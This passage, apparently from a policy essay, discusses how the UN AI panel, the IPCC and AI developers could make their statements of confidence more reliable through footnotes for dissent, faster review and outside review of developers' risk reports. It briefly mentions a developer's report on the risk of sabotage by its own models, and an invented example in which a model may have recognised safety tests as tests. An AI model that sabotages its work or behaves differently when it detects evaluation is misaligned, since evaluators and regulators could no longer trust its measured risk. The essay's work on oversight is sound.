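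Independence alone would not make the panel's statements of confidence reliable. The error in the glacier sentence did not require interference by a government or company. A panel with no conflicts of interest could still call a finding "documented" on the basis of a lawsuit. Disclosure helps a reader judge whether the writers had a motive to overstate a finding, but only the evidence and the reasoning can show whether they did. If the panel has time for only one reform before May, written reasons for each level of confidence would do more good than a database of interests.

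Tucker and colleagues work at the AI Policy Lab in Sweden, which had proposed in a submission to the United Nations that a scientific advisory board oversee the panel and review its work (AI Policy Lab, 2025). Such a board could check the reasons for the panel's statements of confidence, provided it had the right to publish its objections.

### Footnotes for those who disagree

A panel that works fast can't resolve every disagreement, but it can publish the ones that remain. Before the panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that experts draft the annual report and include all credible positions. A council of 40 member states would then review it. Any of these states could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority.

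This makes it harder for a single government to delay a report than it is under the IPCC's search for consensus, since a delegate who objects to "very likely" can say so in a footnote. However, 27 of the 40 states could change "very likely" to "likely" against the experts' advice. Morse and colleagues accept this because they think governments are more likely to use a report they have approved, and because they expect AI to raise questions beyond the scope of a traditional scientific panel. It would be safer to let the majority add its own statement next to the experts' rating, because a vote shows what governments want rather than how good the evidence is.

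The General Assembly chose a panel without such a council, so this version of the proposal is no longer an option. The panel's forty members could still use footnotes. These would be more useful than footnotes by governments, because a note by an economist on the panel about a finding on jobs is evidence of how far the experts agree, while a note that a country rejects a finding is mainly evidence about that country.

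A footnote about a disagreement among experts needs to state how many hold each view and why they disagree. A footnote with invented figures might read: "Thirty-four members have medium confidence in this finding. Six have low confidence, because both studies come from high-income countries." With a footnote like this, the members don't have to negotiate wording that satisfies all forty of them.

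### One year or seven

Assessment cycles take six to seven years at the IPCC and three years at its counterpart for biodiversity, according to Oweke. The AI panel has to report every year. Oweke believes the long cycles allow extensive review and help reports stand up to scrutiny. He also notes that the panel's thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports.

A seven-year cycle would be far too slow for AI capabilities. The panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would double 12 to 21 times in one cycle. Ressa said at the briefing that the panel's numbers ran only through May, and that May already felt like a while ago.

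Findings go out of date at different speeds. A benchmark score may last three months, while a conclusion about how institutions shape the effects of automation should last for years if it is correct. The panel could publish scores quickly, with a date and little review, and hold longer-lasting conclusions for a full review. The lesson it drew from American and Danish employment data would have benefited from a few more months of review.

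Review also takes less time if it concentrates on the key findings. Suppose a report has 60 of them, each with a written account of the evidence, and two outside reviewers each spend two hours on every finding. That is 240 hours of work, which twenty reviewers could finish in 12 hours each, well within a month. They would miss errors in minor sentences and could not replace specialists who read whole chapters. But the review is short enough that the speed of AI development would not justify publishing key findings unchecked.

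### Outside review of developers' risk reports

Developers who publish risk assessments of their own models need outside review even more. At the briefing, Ressa pointed out that companies set the danger thresholds for their own models, with no external verification.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with a review by METR. The report rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with the rating but had reservations about some of the arguments for it. Those reservations still matter, because an argument that is weak for the current models may fail for later ones.

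A reviewer would have struggled to dispute the rating itself, because "very low" was as vague here as in Anthropic's later system cards. Companies that rate risks in words without numbers protect themselves from such disputes, whether they intend to or not.

An outside reviewer may also depend on the developer. In METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied much of the evidence and had to approve the text before publication. Developers usually choose their reviewers, and a reviewer who publishes an embarrassing disagreement may not be invited again. To judge an outside review, readers need to know who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and whether the developer could have stopped publication.

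Much of the evidence will have to stay confidential, since a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge could help an attacker. A reviewer can still publish a level of confidence without the evidence. For example, a reviewer might write (again with invented figures): "The developer puts the probability of serious misuse within a year at 0.1–1%. After seeing the unpublished tests, we put it at 1–5%, mainly because the model may have recognised them as tests." A regulator would learn that there was a serious disagreement and what it was about, without the reviewer revealing anything useful to an attacker.

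### A reviewer for confidence alone

An assessment could appoint a few outside reviewers to check only its statements of confidence, not its style, coverage or citations. They should first rate each finding from its traceable account with the authors' rating hidden, so that they don't drift towards it. Suppose they rate 30 findings and disagree with the authors on nine, giving a lower rating on eight of those. The authors are then probably overconfident, or the reviewers too cautious, because if disagreements were equally likely to go either way, at least eight of the nine would be lower only about 2% of the time.

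They would then go through each finding with a short list of questions. The table applies the list to two claims that got through.

| Question | Himalayan glaciers (IPCC, 2007) | Self-driving laboratories (UN panel, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Is this claim in the cited source? | Yes, but the source had copied it | No, the researchers measured data, not speed of discovery |
| Where did the evidence originally come from? | One scientist's remark in a magazine | One laboratory's experiment on one material |
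| What result would prove the claim wrong? | Glaciers remaining after 2035 | Unclear, because "speed of materials discovery" has no definition |
| Is the wording on the document's scale? | No, "very high" was not a likelihood term | The document has no scale |
| Do other passages agree? | No, the next sentence left 100,000 km² of ice | No, two later sections describe an increase in data |
| What level does the evidence support? | None, so the authors should have cut the claim | Perhaps medium for the increase in data, none for discovery |

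A careful reader with access to the sources would have been enough for every row except the last, where a glaciologist or a chemist would have been useful.

The reviewers should also ask the authors about the assessment as a whole. Who on the team would have chosen a different confidence level for a headline finding, and why? Which objections did the authors reject without new evidence? If one widely cited study were wrong, which findings would lose their support, and could a reader tell?
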